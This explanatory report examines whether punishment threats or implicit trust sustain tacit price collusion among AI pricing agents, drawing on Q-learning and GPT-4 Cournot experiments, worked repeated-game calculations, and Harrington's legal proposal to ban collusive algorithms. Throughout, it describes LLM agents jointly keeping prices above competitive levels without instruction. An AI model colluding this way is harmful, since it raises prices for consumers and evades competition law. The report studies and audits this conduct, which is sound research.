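# Punishment threats and implicit trust as explanations of collusion among competing AI agents

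## How rival agents set prices, and what counts as collusion

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms jointly keep their prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Economists have written about it since at least the 1960s, and it has always been hard to address under competition law, which targets explicit agreements. The subject became more pressing once firms began using software to set prices. In simulated markets, pricing programs often charge more than the competitive price, even though nobody told them to collude and they cannot communicate with each other. Some of these programs are simple learning algorithms, while the newer ones are agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

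Researchers disagree about what keeps such prices high. Each agent may expect its rival to punish a price cut. Or the agents may show something like implicit trust, meaning an unspoken expectation that the rival will hold back and a disposition to do the same even when cutting the price would be more profitable. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, give reasons to doubt that their language-model agents simply failed to optimise. They suggest that the agents understood that lower joint output raises profits, and that threats might make a deviation unprofitable in the end. Prices might also stay high without either punishment or trust.

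### Competing on price and competing on output

Economists use two basic models of competition among a few firms. In Bertrand competition, each firm posts a price and customers decide how much to buy from each. In the textbook version, the goods are identical and every customer goes to the cheapest seller, so a firm that charges more than its cost can lose all its customers to a rival that charges a cent less. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the single price at which everything sells.

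A Cournot example illustrates the competitive and monopoly benchmarks. Suppose the price equals 120 minus the total output of two firms, and production costs nothing. If each firm produces 40 units, the price is 40, each earns 1,600, and neither can gain by changing only its own output. This is the Nash equilibrium of the single-period game, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. If each produces 30 units instead, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,800, half the maximum profit a monopolist could earn. A firm shows restraint when it produces less than the amount that would maximise its own profit this period or, in a Bertrand market, charges more than the price that would.

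A myopic best response is the choice that maximises this period's profit given what the rival did last period. Against a rival producing 30 units, that choice is 45 units, which earns 2,025. If both firms start at 30 and always respond this way, each firm's output goes to 45, 37.5, 41.25 and so on until it settles at 40. Myopic best response therefore moves firms from restraint back to the benchmark, which makes it a useful comparison for agents that behave differently.

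### The standard test market

Most of the pricing experiments use one and the same Bertrand market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used for their study of simple learning algorithms, and which *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes as the field's standard benchmark. Two sellers each pay a cost of 1 per unit. Their products are similar but not identical, and the share of customers who buy from seller *i* follows a logit formula:

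$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing, so customers leave the market as prices rise. The 0.25 controls how readily they switch between sellers. Because the formula is smooth, a seller who undercuts wins only some of the rival's customers, and the Nash price stays well above cost. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) puts the Nash price at about 1.473 and the joint-monopoly price at about 1.925. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive.

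The collusion index places an observed price between those two points: 0 at the Nash price, 1 at the monopoly price. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-ran the Calvano experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents, the average price was 1.775 once the agents had settled down. The index is then

$$\frac{1.775-1.473}{1.925-1.473}=\frac{0.302}{0.452}\approx 0.668$$

or about two thirds of the way to monopoly. Prices can also overshoot the monopoly level, in which case the index exceeds 1.

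Calvano and colleagues build their index from profits instead of prices, which can make the same behaviour look more collusive. If both sellers charge 1.775, each earns a profit of 0.322 per period, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The profit index is then 0.87, while the price index is about two-thirds. The two differ because profits hardly change with price near the monopoly level.

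### Why restraint is puzzling

Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one of them considers a cut. Its myopic best response is about 1.66, and the logit formula gives the profits for that single period:

| Prices | Seller A earns | Seller B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

A's price cut is a deviation, meaning that one agent drops below the shared price while its rival keeps to it. The cut raises A's profit by 22 per cent and leaves B worse off than under ordinary competition. B has the same incentive to cut, and this incentive exists at every shared price above 1.473. Two myopic sellers starting from the monopoly price would cut to about 1.66, then 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49, and end at the Nash price. It is therefore puzzling when two agents stay at 1.775 for thousands of periods,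 because each could earn more at once by undercutting the other.

A myopic seller lowers its price when its rival does, even without intending to punish anyone. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a seller in this market who only best-responds cuts its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much as its rival did. A price cut that follows a rival's is therefore weak evidence of retaliation unless it is larger than that. When firms compete on output, the best response to a rival's expansion is usually to produce less. In the Cournot example, if one firm expands from 40 units to 50, the other's best response is to shrink from 40 to 35.

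Threats do not work in a single-round game because there is no later round in which to carry them out, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains. When the same sellers meet every period, a price cut today can affect what the rival charges tomorrow. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit next period. At δ = 0, a seller counts only the immediate gain from a cut. A steady profit π for ever is worth π/(1 − δ), or twenty periods' profit at δ = 0.95, the value in the Calvano experiment. Sharing the monopoly profit for ever is then worth about 6.7, and competing for ever about 4.5. The one-off gain from undercutting, roughly 0.07, is much smaller than the difference. Calvano and colleagues calculate that if a single cut led to Nash prices ever after (a rule called grim trigger), cutting from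 the monopoly price would stop being profitable once δ passed about 0.4.

Patience alone doesn't explain why a seller would keep its price high. A high discount factor makes future profits worth protecting, but a price cut puts them at risk only if the rival would respond to it. If the rival would keep charging 1.925 regardless, even a perfectly patient seller should cut. An agent that doesn't cut either expects a response that would make cutting unprofitable or has some other reason. It may simply never have found out that cutting is profitable.

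### The two kinds of agent

The older experiments use tabular Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error and starts with no knowledge of the market. In the Calvano set-up, each seller chooses among 15 prices and remembers only its own and its rival's price from the last period, so it can be in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Its table has one cell for each price it might charge in each situation, or 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell contains an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation.

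Every period the agent charges a price *p* in the current situation *s*, collects a profit π, sees the new situation *s′*, and revises the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right]$$

The learning rate α is the weight on new information, 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose a cell contains 6.0, the period's profit is 0.34 and the best cell in the new situation contains 6.5. The bracket equals 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.5 = 6.515, and the cell moves to 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × 6.515, about 6.08. A rival's reaction affects the estimates only through the term in δ. If the rival answers low prices with low prices, situations that include a recent price cut become less valuable, and the estimated value of cutting the price falls.

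To fill the table, the agent must try prices that look bad. It picks at random almost every time at first, then less and less often. At the main setting, it still picks at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods. At a middling setting of the learning and exploration rates, the Calvano agents took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, meaning that neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 consecutive periods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that agents cannot learn to collude while both are still choosing at random, because a rival that prices at random neither punishes price cuts nor rewards restraint.

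Experimenters can then switch learning off. This leaves a frozen policy, a fixed rule that assigns one price to each of the 225 situations. They can use it to look up what the agent would do in situations that never arose.

A language-model agent has no such table. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) placed such agents in the same logit market for runs of 300 periods. In each period, the model receives a prompt containing an instruction to maximise the user's long-run profit, the unit cost, a price ceiling, a record of the last 100 periods (both sellers' prices, and the agent's own sales and profits), and the notes on plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous period. The model then explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. The prompt does not give the demand formula, suggest retaliation or cooperation, or mention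 that the competitor is also a program.

The model doesn't change during the run. Each call is a separate computation with no memory of the last, so the agent can adapt only through the market record and its own notes. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), language-model agents reach supracompetitive prices within a few dozen periods. What the model absorbed from its training text, which may include a good deal about price wars, probably helps explain this speed. The setup is similar in Cournot experiments, except that Deshpande and Jacobson's agents see total output and the market price instead of the rival's price.

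These differences make it risky to apply findings about one kind of agent to the other. A trained Q-learner has usually played the same rival for hundreds of thousands of periods. A language-model agent has played for at most a few hundred, and may have been cautious from the start.

### Three questions about a high price

Discussions of algorithmic collusion often run together whether prices are high, how they came to be high, and what keeps them high.

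Agents' prices, measured by an index, aren't always high. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the Fish experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the Nash price in 76 per cent of runs when the instruction stressed profitability, but in only 29 per cent when it mentioned that undercutting increases sales. Fish and colleagues' original GPT-4 agents had priced above the competitive level under both instructions.

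The other two questions are easier to confuse, but an experiment by Tran and Yu separates them. Unlike Fish and colleagues, they further trained a small language model on the pricing game. They trained one version against a scripted rival that copied its last price, so the rival matched every cut, and the model learned to keep its price high. When they then paired it with a copy of itself, both kept charging about twice their cost, which was above the monopoly price. But when they forced one copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for a single period, the other did not react, and the cut was profitable. Punishment therefore explains how the price became high but not what kept it high, because neither seller was punishing cuts by then.

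A second version was trained against a rival that sometimes cheated by undercutting. Paired with its own copy, it reached practically the same price and profit as the first pair, so nobody could have distinguished the two pairs by any index of prices or profits. But when one agent in the second pair was forced to cut its price, the other matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. The loss was small, and only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its price in this way.

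Definitions of "collusion" have tended to presuppose what sustains it. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in reserving the word for high prices that rest on a scheme of reward and punishment. Fish and colleagues use it much more broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to by humans. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) identifies at least three distinct phenomena that go by the name, including the "spurious" collusion of programs that have no memory and so cannot punish a rival. On Harrington's definition, it makes no sense to ask whether punishment or trust sustains collusion, because there is no collusion without punishment. The broader sense, in which tacit collusion means only that rivals jointly keep prices supracompetitive without agreeing or communicating, leaves open what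 keeps them there. Punishment threats and implicit trust are competing answers to that question, which the rest of this report addresses.

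## The Cournot experiment that raised the question

Deshpande and Jacobson raised the question of whether punishment or trust explains the collusion in a preprint posted on 24 January 2026. They let language-model agents compete on output, and prices settled well above the Nash level. From this they inferred that the agents' strategy contained "either a threat mechanism to deter unilateral deviations" or some "implicit trust". They did not test which, leaving that to further research. How far the inference holds depends on their market, which has some unusual properties, and on the rivals the agents faced.

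### The market and the agents

In the two-firm version, each firm chooses every period how much to produce and how much to invest in cheaper production. If *Q* is the two firms' total output and *b* is what one firm invests, the price and that firm's cost per unit are

$$p=\frac{300}{Q},\qquad w=1-\sqrt{\frac{b}{60}},\qquad 0\le b\le 15$$

Investing the full 15 lowers a firm's unit cost from 1 to 0.5 for one period, so the firm has to invest again each period. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 150 units, invests 15 and earns 60, and the price is 1.

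This demand curve has an elasticity of −1, so total revenue is 300 at any output (300/*Q* times *Q*). The firms divide that fixed sum in proportion to what they produce, and every unit costs money to make, so their joint profit keeps rising as output falls towards zero. There is therefore no finite monopoly output and no monopoly price. Deshpande and Jacobson don't discuss this, but it means that nobody can compute a collusion index for their market. *Institutional AI* (2026), another study of language models in Cournot competition, used a linear demand curve and so had a monopoly benchmark as well as a Nash one. In Deshpande and Jacobson's market, a price of 1.8 can be compared only with the Nash price, which it exceeds by 80 per cent.

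The agents run on GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. Each period, the model receives the full record of its own output, investment, costs and profits, along with total output, the price and the notes it wrote last time. With two firms, it can calculate its rival's exact output by subtracting its own from the total. In the prompt, which they adapted from Fish and colleagues, Deshpande and Jacobson ask the model to maximize profit and encourage it to explore widely before settling on a strategy. The prompt omits the demand formula, the rival's identity and the length of the game, but it states that the firm last produced about 150 units at a price of 1 while investing the maximum. The model is therefore given the Nash equilibrium from the start, though it isn't labeled as such.

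### Results with two firms

GPT-4 met three kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the Nash output every period | 3 | GPT-4 settles on the Nash choices in all three, after 30 periods on average |
| Plays its myopic best response to last period's output | 3 | Average prices of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 |
| Another GPT-4 agent | 9 | Average prices from 1.10 to over 1.80 |

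In the nine 300-period runs against itself, GPT-4 cut its output, in some cases to about half the Nash level. Investment never fell below about 80 per cent of its Nash level. If both firms produced 75 units, the price would be 2 and each would earn 97.5 instead of 60. The agents' actual profits were also usually above 60, although they did not always share the gain evenly. The paper's abstract puts the highest prices at 200 per cent *above* Nash, or triple the Nash price, while the body puts them at 200 per cent *of* Nash, or double. Only the second figure is consistent with output falling by half.

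The self-play results come from only a few runs of GPT-4. Against the fixed Nash player, GPT-4 Turbo found the Nash choices in one run out of three and GPT-4o in two out of three. Deshpande and Jacobson call it counterintuitive that these newer models did worse than GPT-4. They did not test the newer models in self-play, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have shown the same restraint against a copy of itself.

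### Did the agents simply fail to optimise?

Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the low output was deliberate, although poor choices could also have led to high prices. They give three reasons: GPT-4 played well against the other two opponents, it got the investment decision nearly right even when its output was far from Nash, and best-response play would have returned the market to Nash in about three steps from every point the agents reached.

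The evidence from the other opponents is weaker than it looks. If the rival produces *q* units, a fully invested firm's best response is

$$R(q)=\sqrt{600\,q}-q$$

Against a rival that always produces 150, this gives 150. Against a best-response player, an agent might do better by looking ahead and choosing the output that draws the most favourable reply, but in this market the most profitable output to commit to is again 150. So both tests have the same right answer, and the prompt contains it. A firm that produces 135 units against a rival's 150 earns 59.6 instead of 60, so profits give only weak guidance near that point. It's hard to know how much GPT-4 worked out from feedback and how much it took from the prompt. It did try other outputs before settling, at least in the one run that the paper plots, and it moved away from 150 when it played against itself with the same number in the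 prompt, so it wasn't merely repeating what it was told. But these results give little indication of how well GPT-4 would respond to a rival producing, say, 80 units, since no opponent held its output at a restrained level.

Investment was an easier decision than output. Under the cost formula, any firm that makes more than 60 units does best by investing the full 15, whatever its rival does. An agent could get this right by leaving last period's figure unchanged. Investing well is therefore weak evidence of skill at choosing output, where the best choice depends on the rival. Deshpande and Jacobson also confirmed that full investment was optimal at every point in the two-firm runs, though the agents sometimes invested less.

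The three-step result comes from the shape of the demand curve. Two firms that start at 75 units and then best-respond go to 137 and 149.7. Starting from 10 units, they go to 67, 134 and 149.5. The market would return to Nash in a few steps from almost any output, including one an agent had picked at random. But the simulated firms know the demand formula, which GPT-4 had to infer. The simulation therefore shows that a player with the formula could reach Nash, but not whether GPT-4 could have found its best response and declined to play it.

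Deshpande and Jacobson make the same argument for their five-firm market, where they report that best responses lead back to Nash within six iterations. However, Lampart (2012) proved that with this kind of demand and identical costs, simultaneous best responses converge to the equilibrium when there are two or three firms but generally move away from it when there are more than four, an instability Puu (2008) also describes. The five firms in the experiment have different costs, but their formulas give the same result. If all five start 10 per cent below their Nash outputs and best-respond at once, total output goes from 900 to about 1,140, then 780, then 1,280, moving further from the Nash total of 1,000 each time. If they adjust one after another, the total is already 1,008 after one round. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024)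 describes the same contrast for linear demand, where firms reach Nash if they take turns but can end up alternating between two outputs forever if they move together. The six-iteration figure presumably comes from firms that took turns, whereas the agents in the experiment all moved at once. Still, overshooting would make prices swing around the benchmark, and it would not explain averages well above it.

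The pattern of the results is better evidence against a failure to optimise. All nine self-play runs ended with prices above Nash, and GPT-4 priced above Nash only when it faced another GPT-4. An agent that was merely bad at the task should have erred in both directions and against every opponent. But threat and trust are not the only other possible explanations, because agents that adjust by trial and error can also gradually come to restrict output. People seem to do something similar. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, human subjects who did not know the payoff function competed hard at first, then after about 100 periods began to cut output until it was well within the collusive range.

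### Five firms, one of them small

The larger market has five firms with Nash shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, and GPT-4 runs all of them. In three runs of 300 periods, average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above Nash. The four larger firms produced less than their Nash output, while the smallest produced more and its profit rose to more than twice the Nash level. Deshpande and Jacobson take the smallest firm's higher output as a sign that GPT-4 has no built-in tendency to produce little.

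Period after period, the small firm profits from the others' restraint while showing none itself, and nobody appears to punish it. This might seem to count against the threat explanation, but Deshpande and Jacobson reply that the firm is too small to bring the arrangement down. That is roughly right for a modest expansion. If the price is 1.20 and the small firm raises its output by half, from its Nash level of 50 units to 75, the price falls to about 1.17. Its best response, however, would be about 125 units, which would lower the price to 1.10 and erase half of the price increase over the Nash level. How far the others could tolerate the small firm therefore depends on how much it overproduced.

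Even then, a threat among the four large firms could hold despite the small one's behaviour. To punish it they would have to flood the market, giving up their own gains to discipline a firm with a twentieth of the sales, so it would make sense to exempt it from the threat. They may also have tolerated the small firm simply because they didn't know what it was doing. Each agent sees only total output, so when the total rises it can't tell which of its four rivals is responsible.

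Trust doesn't explain the small firm's behavior any better. If GPT-4 tended to answer restraint with restraint, the small firm's agent should have held back too, because its rivals were holding back a great deal. The firm didn't need a clever strategy to earn its high profit. Its unit cost is 0.95, so at a price of 1.12 its margin rises from 0.05 to 0.17, which would more than triple its profit even with no increase in output.

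### Replacing the large firms with best-response players

Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest firm, or the two largest, with players that always choose their myopic best response. They present this as a form of regulation in which an authority would oblige only the dominant firms to play this way. Prices fell towards Nash with one firm replaced, and came close to it with the top two replaced, which together have 60 per cent of the market. The results were similar in a six-firm market, where prices averaged over each run were up to 15 per cent above Nash without regulation, within 5 per cent of it with the top firm regulated, and at Nash with the top two regulated. Each regulated scenario had three runs in the five-firm market and two in the six-firm one.

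A good part of this effect would occur even if the remaining agents changed nothing. If all five firms produce 80 per cent of their Nash output, the price is 1.25. If the largest firm alone then switches to its best response, it produces more and the price drops to 1.12. If the two largest switch, the price is about 1.05. In the experiment, the remaining GPT-4 agents also moved closer to their Nash outputs, so the regulated firms did influence the others, but the fall in price overstates that influence.

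The smallest firm no longer overproduced by a wide margin once the top two were best-response players. Deshpande and Jacobson attribute this to a heightened competitive threat, since the middle-sized firms now lead the unregulated group and might find the smallest firm's expansion significant. A simpler explanation works equally well, which is that the smallest firm's best response returns to 50 units once the others produce their Nash outputs.

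The regulation experiment doesn't help to choose between threat and trust either. A best-response player doesn't punish or return favours. The other agents can't deter it with the threat of punishment, and it exploits any trust they show, so both explanations predict output near the Nash level. An agent that only follows its own profits would end up near Nash as well.

Best-response regulation may not work as a remedy in markets where firms compete on price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) set language-model agents against simple rules such as short-term undercutting, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. The agents quickly found that they could post a high price for the rule to follow, which kept both sellers' prices well above cost. GPT-4 could not benefit this way in the two-firm Cournot market, because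 leading a best-response player there gains nothing.

### What the design leaves open

Deshpande and Jacobson mention only threats in their introduction and raise trust later as an alternative. In their conclusion, they suggest that their findings challenge the view that successful collusion needs monitoring and enforcement. The experiment didn't measure enforcement, so it doesn't establish that the agents sustained high prices without monitoring or enforcement.

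Measuring punishment requires forcing an agent to deviate, as Tran and Yu did with their pricing agents. Deshpande and Jacobson never did this. Punishment was feasible in their two-firm market, because each agent could have spotted a deviation at once. The agents also wrote down their plans and insights every period, but the paper reports no analysis of what they wrote about their rivals.

A later Cournot study, Yao, Chen and Zhang's *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), did force a deviation, on a small scale. It used Google's Gemini Pro in a game where the Nash output is 5 and the best joint output is 3.75 each. Two agents had reached 3.75 when the experimenters made one of them produce 5.625. The other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut its output to 2.5. Yao and colleagues read this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. However,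 a self-interested agent would have made most of the increase anyway, because the best response to 5.625 is about 4.69. Only the last 0.31 units look like punishment, and they barely lowered the agent's payoff. The agents also knew the payoff formula, and the only cooperative prompt printed in the paper, for a related resource-sharing game, instructs the agent to punish a rival who exploits it.

The five-firm runs are even harder to interpret, because no agent could identify a deviator. The agents therefore couldn't punish one firm in particular, but they could still have relied on a collective threat, under which everyone expands output whenever the total rises, whoever caused the rise. Similarly, an agent that can't see what any single rival does can only trust the market as a whole. Yao and colleagues found that cooperation among several Gemini agents broke down when the agents saw only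 total output, and that they then behaved somewhat erratically. GPT-4 kept prices up with no more information. The two studies differ in model, prompt and demand, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the possibility that high prices among GPT-4's five firms did not depend on watching any particular rival.

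## The case for punishment threats

On the punishment view, an agent shows restraint because it expects to lose more than it gains by deviating. This requires foresight but not goodwill. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, bases a legal proposal on this view. Harrington likens collusion to a contract that the firms must enforce themselves because no third party will. A firm keeps its price high because it believes its rivals will respond to a high price today with high prices tomorrow, and to a low price with low ones.

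Long before pricing software existed, economists worked out how such a contract could hold. We can use their models to calculate how harsh a threat must be, and how patient the agents must be, for restraint to pay.

### Friedman's trigger strategy

The simplest threat is grim trigger, also called the trigger strategy, in which players respond to a single deviation by producing the Nash output from then on. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, applied it to games that the same players repeat forever. Most early work on repeated games assumed that players didn't discount the future, but the game theorists Fudenberg and Maskin name Friedman as an early exception. Discounting makes it possible to ask how patient players must be for a threat to work.

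Deshpande and Jacobson's two-firm market makes a convenient example. If we scale it so that the two Nash outputs add up to 100 units instead of 300, the price is 100 divided by total output, each unit costs 0.5 to make, and each firm invests a fixed 5 per period. A firm that produces *q* units against a rival's *r* earns

$$\pi=\frac{100\,q}{q+r}-0.5\,q-5$$

At the Nash output of 50 units each, a firm earns 50 − 25 − 5 = 20. If both produce 25, they still split revenue of 100 evenly but spend half as much on production, so each earns 50 − 12.5 − 5 = 32.5.

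Now suppose one firm deviates while the other stays at 25. An extra unit brings in 100 × 25/(*q* + 25)² and costs 0.5, and profit peaks where the two are equal:

$$(q+25)^2=5000,\qquad q=70.7-25=45.7$$

The deviator's profit is then 64.64 − 22.86 − 5, or about 36.8.

| Outputs | Price | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both produce 50 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| Both produce 25 | 2.00 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
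| A produces 45.7, B stays at 25 | 1.41 | 36.8 | 17.9 |

Under the trigger strategy, A earns 36.8 once and 20 in every later period. If it keeps to 25 units, it earns 32.5 in every period. With a discount factor of δ, restraint pays if

$$\frac{32.5}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;36.8+\frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 32.5 ≥ 36.8(1 − δ) + 20δ, and therefore

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{36.8-32.5}{36.8-20}=\frac{4.3}{16.8}\approx 0.26$$

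So the threat deters any firm that values profit next period at least about a quarter as much as profit today. At δ = 0.95, restraint is worth 650 and deviation about 417.

The threshold varies with the market and with how far the firms hold back. In the linear example, where the price is 120 minus total output, the same calculation gives (2,025 − 1,800)/(2,025 − 1,600), or 0.53. In the Cournot study's market, a threat can sustain mild restraint, with each firm producing 40 units, at a discount factor of only 0.10, while 20 units each requires 0.31. Impatient firms can therefore still collude, but only by restricting output less. Collusion is also harder with more firms. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on implicit cartels, shows that with linear demand the threshold for monopoly output rises towards 1 as firms are added. With five equal firms it is about 0.64.

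### Harsher punishments

A return to Nash output is a fairly mild punishment, and firms can impose harsher ones on each other. In 1988 the economist Dilip Abreu worked out the harshest credible threats, which he called penal codes. A penal code sets a punishment for each firm. A firm triggers its own punishment if it deviates or fails to do its part in punishing another firm. The punishment depends on who deviated, not on how.

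In the carrot-and-stick strategy in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, all the firms flood the market for one period after a deviation and then go back to restraint. Suppose that in the duopoly above both firms must produce 80 units in the punishment period. The price falls to 0.63 and each earns 5 instead of 32.5. A deviator gains 4.3 in the current period but loses 27.5 in the next, so the threat deters at any discount factor above 0.16. A single period at Nash output would cost the deviator only 12.5, so it would deter only at discount factors above 0.34.

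But flooding the market also hurts the firm that does the punishing. If its rival produces 80 units, the firm would earn 8.5 by making about 46, instead of the 5 it earns by punishing. The penal code deters such shirking by repeating the punishment whenever it occurs, so a firm that shirks gains 3.5 now but loses 27.5 in the next period. Shirking is therefore unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.13, and firms patient enough to restrict their output already meet that threshold.

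Friedman's permanent punishment is credible in the narrower sense that, once both firms expect Nash output forever, neither gains by changing its output alone. Still, both would earn 32.5 instead of 20 if they abandoned the punishment, so it is a little hard to believe that they never would. A threat that ends after one bad period doesn't have this problem.

### Punishing when nobody can see who cheated

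So far each firm has been able to see what the others did. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) study a cartel in which each member sees only the market price. That price depends on the other firms' output and on random swings in demand, so a low price might mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. In their model, the firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, then produce the Nash output for a set number of periods before restricting output again.

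Nobody cheats in this arrangement. When the price falls, every firm can work out that weak demand must be the cause, but they punish anyway because cheating would become profitable if they stopped. False alarms weaken the threat. Suppose that the profits in the example are averages over good and bad demand, and that one period in ten brings demand so weak that it looks like cheating. The discount factor needed for a single period of Nash output to deter cheating then rises from 0.34 to about 0.40, because a firm that never cheats is still punished a tenth of the time and so has less to lose by cheating.

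Green and Porter's model shows how a collective threat could have worked among Deshpande and Jacobson's five firms, which saw only total output. Demand in the five firms' market isn't random, but agents that experiment create much the same noise as shifting demand. If punishment were permanent, a single exploratory increase in output could end the collusion, so any threat among such agents would probably have to include some forgiveness.

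### Whether AI agents meet the conditions

A threat deters an agent from deviating only if the rival would notice the deviation and respond in a way that hurts enough, and the agent believes the rival would do so. The agent must also care about later periods.

In most of the experiments, an agent can easily notice a deviation because it sees its rival's last price or can calculate its last output. If the agents are patient, the response does not have to be quick. When the rival takes *k* periods to react, the deviator earns 36.8 in each of them, and the condition in the worked example becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.26. At δ = 0.95, a permanent return to Nash would still deter deviation if the rival took 26 periods to react. Poor data are a bigger obstacle than slow reactions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers who use a trigger strategy but have unequal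 access to market data. The seller with less data cannot reliably detect a price cut, so it cannot credibly threaten to punish one.

An agent's patience is harder to determine. A programmer sets a Q-learner's discount factor, but a language model has no such setting. It is only told to maximise profit, sometimes "long-run" profit, so researchers have to infer its patience from what it does. Fluctuating demand would also change how much patience the firms need to sustain collusion. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), firms are often more tempted to deviate when demand is high, because they can gain more sales at once. Deshpande and Jacobson kept demand fixed, so this complication didn't arise.

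The threat of punishment would fail if both firms knew when the game would end. No punishment can follow the last period, so both would produce the Nash output in it. Their choices in the second-to-last period then couldn't affect the last one, so they would produce the Nash output there too, and so on back to the first period. This argument applies to any repeated game with a known end and a single one-period equilibrium, including Cournot competition. Deshpande and Jacobson's agents played for 300 periods but had no information about when the game would end, so threats could still work.

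The theory's main weakness is that it allows too many outcomes. Patient firms can sustain 25 units each with a suitable threat, but they can also sustain 40, or keep producing 50 forever. The models show that a threat could maintain restraint once it exists, but not how two agents that cannot talk would arrive at the same restrained output or the same punishment. Harrington says that pricing programs certainly can collude, but that whether they can learn to do so needs investigating.

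### How an agent can threaten without speaking

An agent can make a threat simply by reacting to what its rival does. If one firm expanded in the past and the other responded by flooding the market, the first has reason to expect the same again. In a Q-learning agent, this expectation is the lower value its table comes to hold for cutting the price.

A language-model agent can draw the same lesson from its market record and notes, but it may not need any experience of its rival. Keppo and colleagues point out that these models learn from text that includes textbook discussions of oligopoly, and their agents emphasise avoiding destructive price wars when explaining why they price high. A model that has learned this material could begin its first period expecting retaliation.

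General knowledge of price wars is weak evidence of how a particular rival would respond, though. An agent's guess that the rival would punish a deviation may be right if the rival runs on a similar model. If the guess is wrong, the agent will keep passing up a profitable deviation to avoid a punishment that would never come.

### Expecting a punishment and carrying one out

A punishment threat in the full sense requires a rival that would respond to a price cut and an agent that expects that response. Tran and Yu's first pair of agents, which had trained against a rival that matched price cuts, did not meet the first condition. Both kept their prices high as if a cut would bring a response, but neither would have responded to a cut by the other.

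When a threat succeeds, a rival is ready to punish but the agent never deviates. In Friedman's model, nobody deviates, so nobody punishes, and an observer sees only a steady high price. The absence of price wars among Deshpande and Jacobson's agents is therefore no evidence against the punishment view. A price war would not have shown that somebody cheated either, because in Green and Porter's model price wars break out without any cheating.

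This makes the view hard to test by watching a market, because a steady high price would look the same if no threat existed. Forced-deviation tests like Tran and Yu's are therefore needed. When Calvano and colleagues forced one Q-learning agent to cut its price, its rival did the same and both prices then recovered, which they read as punishment. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a real punishment scheme must respond to departures from a set course and make them unprofitable. By this standard, a rule that also responds to price increases could still count, as long as staying on course is more profitable than leaving it.

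### Why the mechanism matters in law

Harrington's definition of collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment. High prices alone don't qualify, since a government price floor could also raise prices. US law doesn't forbid collusion in this sense. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, covers agreements, and courts have nearly always looked for evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington thinks judges settled on communication because they can't observe firms' strategies. When two firms raise their prices together, a court can't see directly whether they are colluding or both face higher costs.

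A pricing program's strategy can, at least in principle, be inspected. Harrington proposes an outright ban on pricing algorithms whose properties support supracompetitive prices, in particular by rewarding and punishing rivals. Investigators would either read the program's code or feed it invented market conditions and record the prices it sets. Reading might work for a Q-learner's table but not for a neural network, which would need the second method, in effect a forced-deviation test. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the ban under its power to act against "unfair methods of competition".

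It is hard to decide which properties to ban, because competitive sellers also react to their rivals' prices. Harrington proposes simulating markets, identifying properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive, and rerunning the simulations with those properties ruled out.

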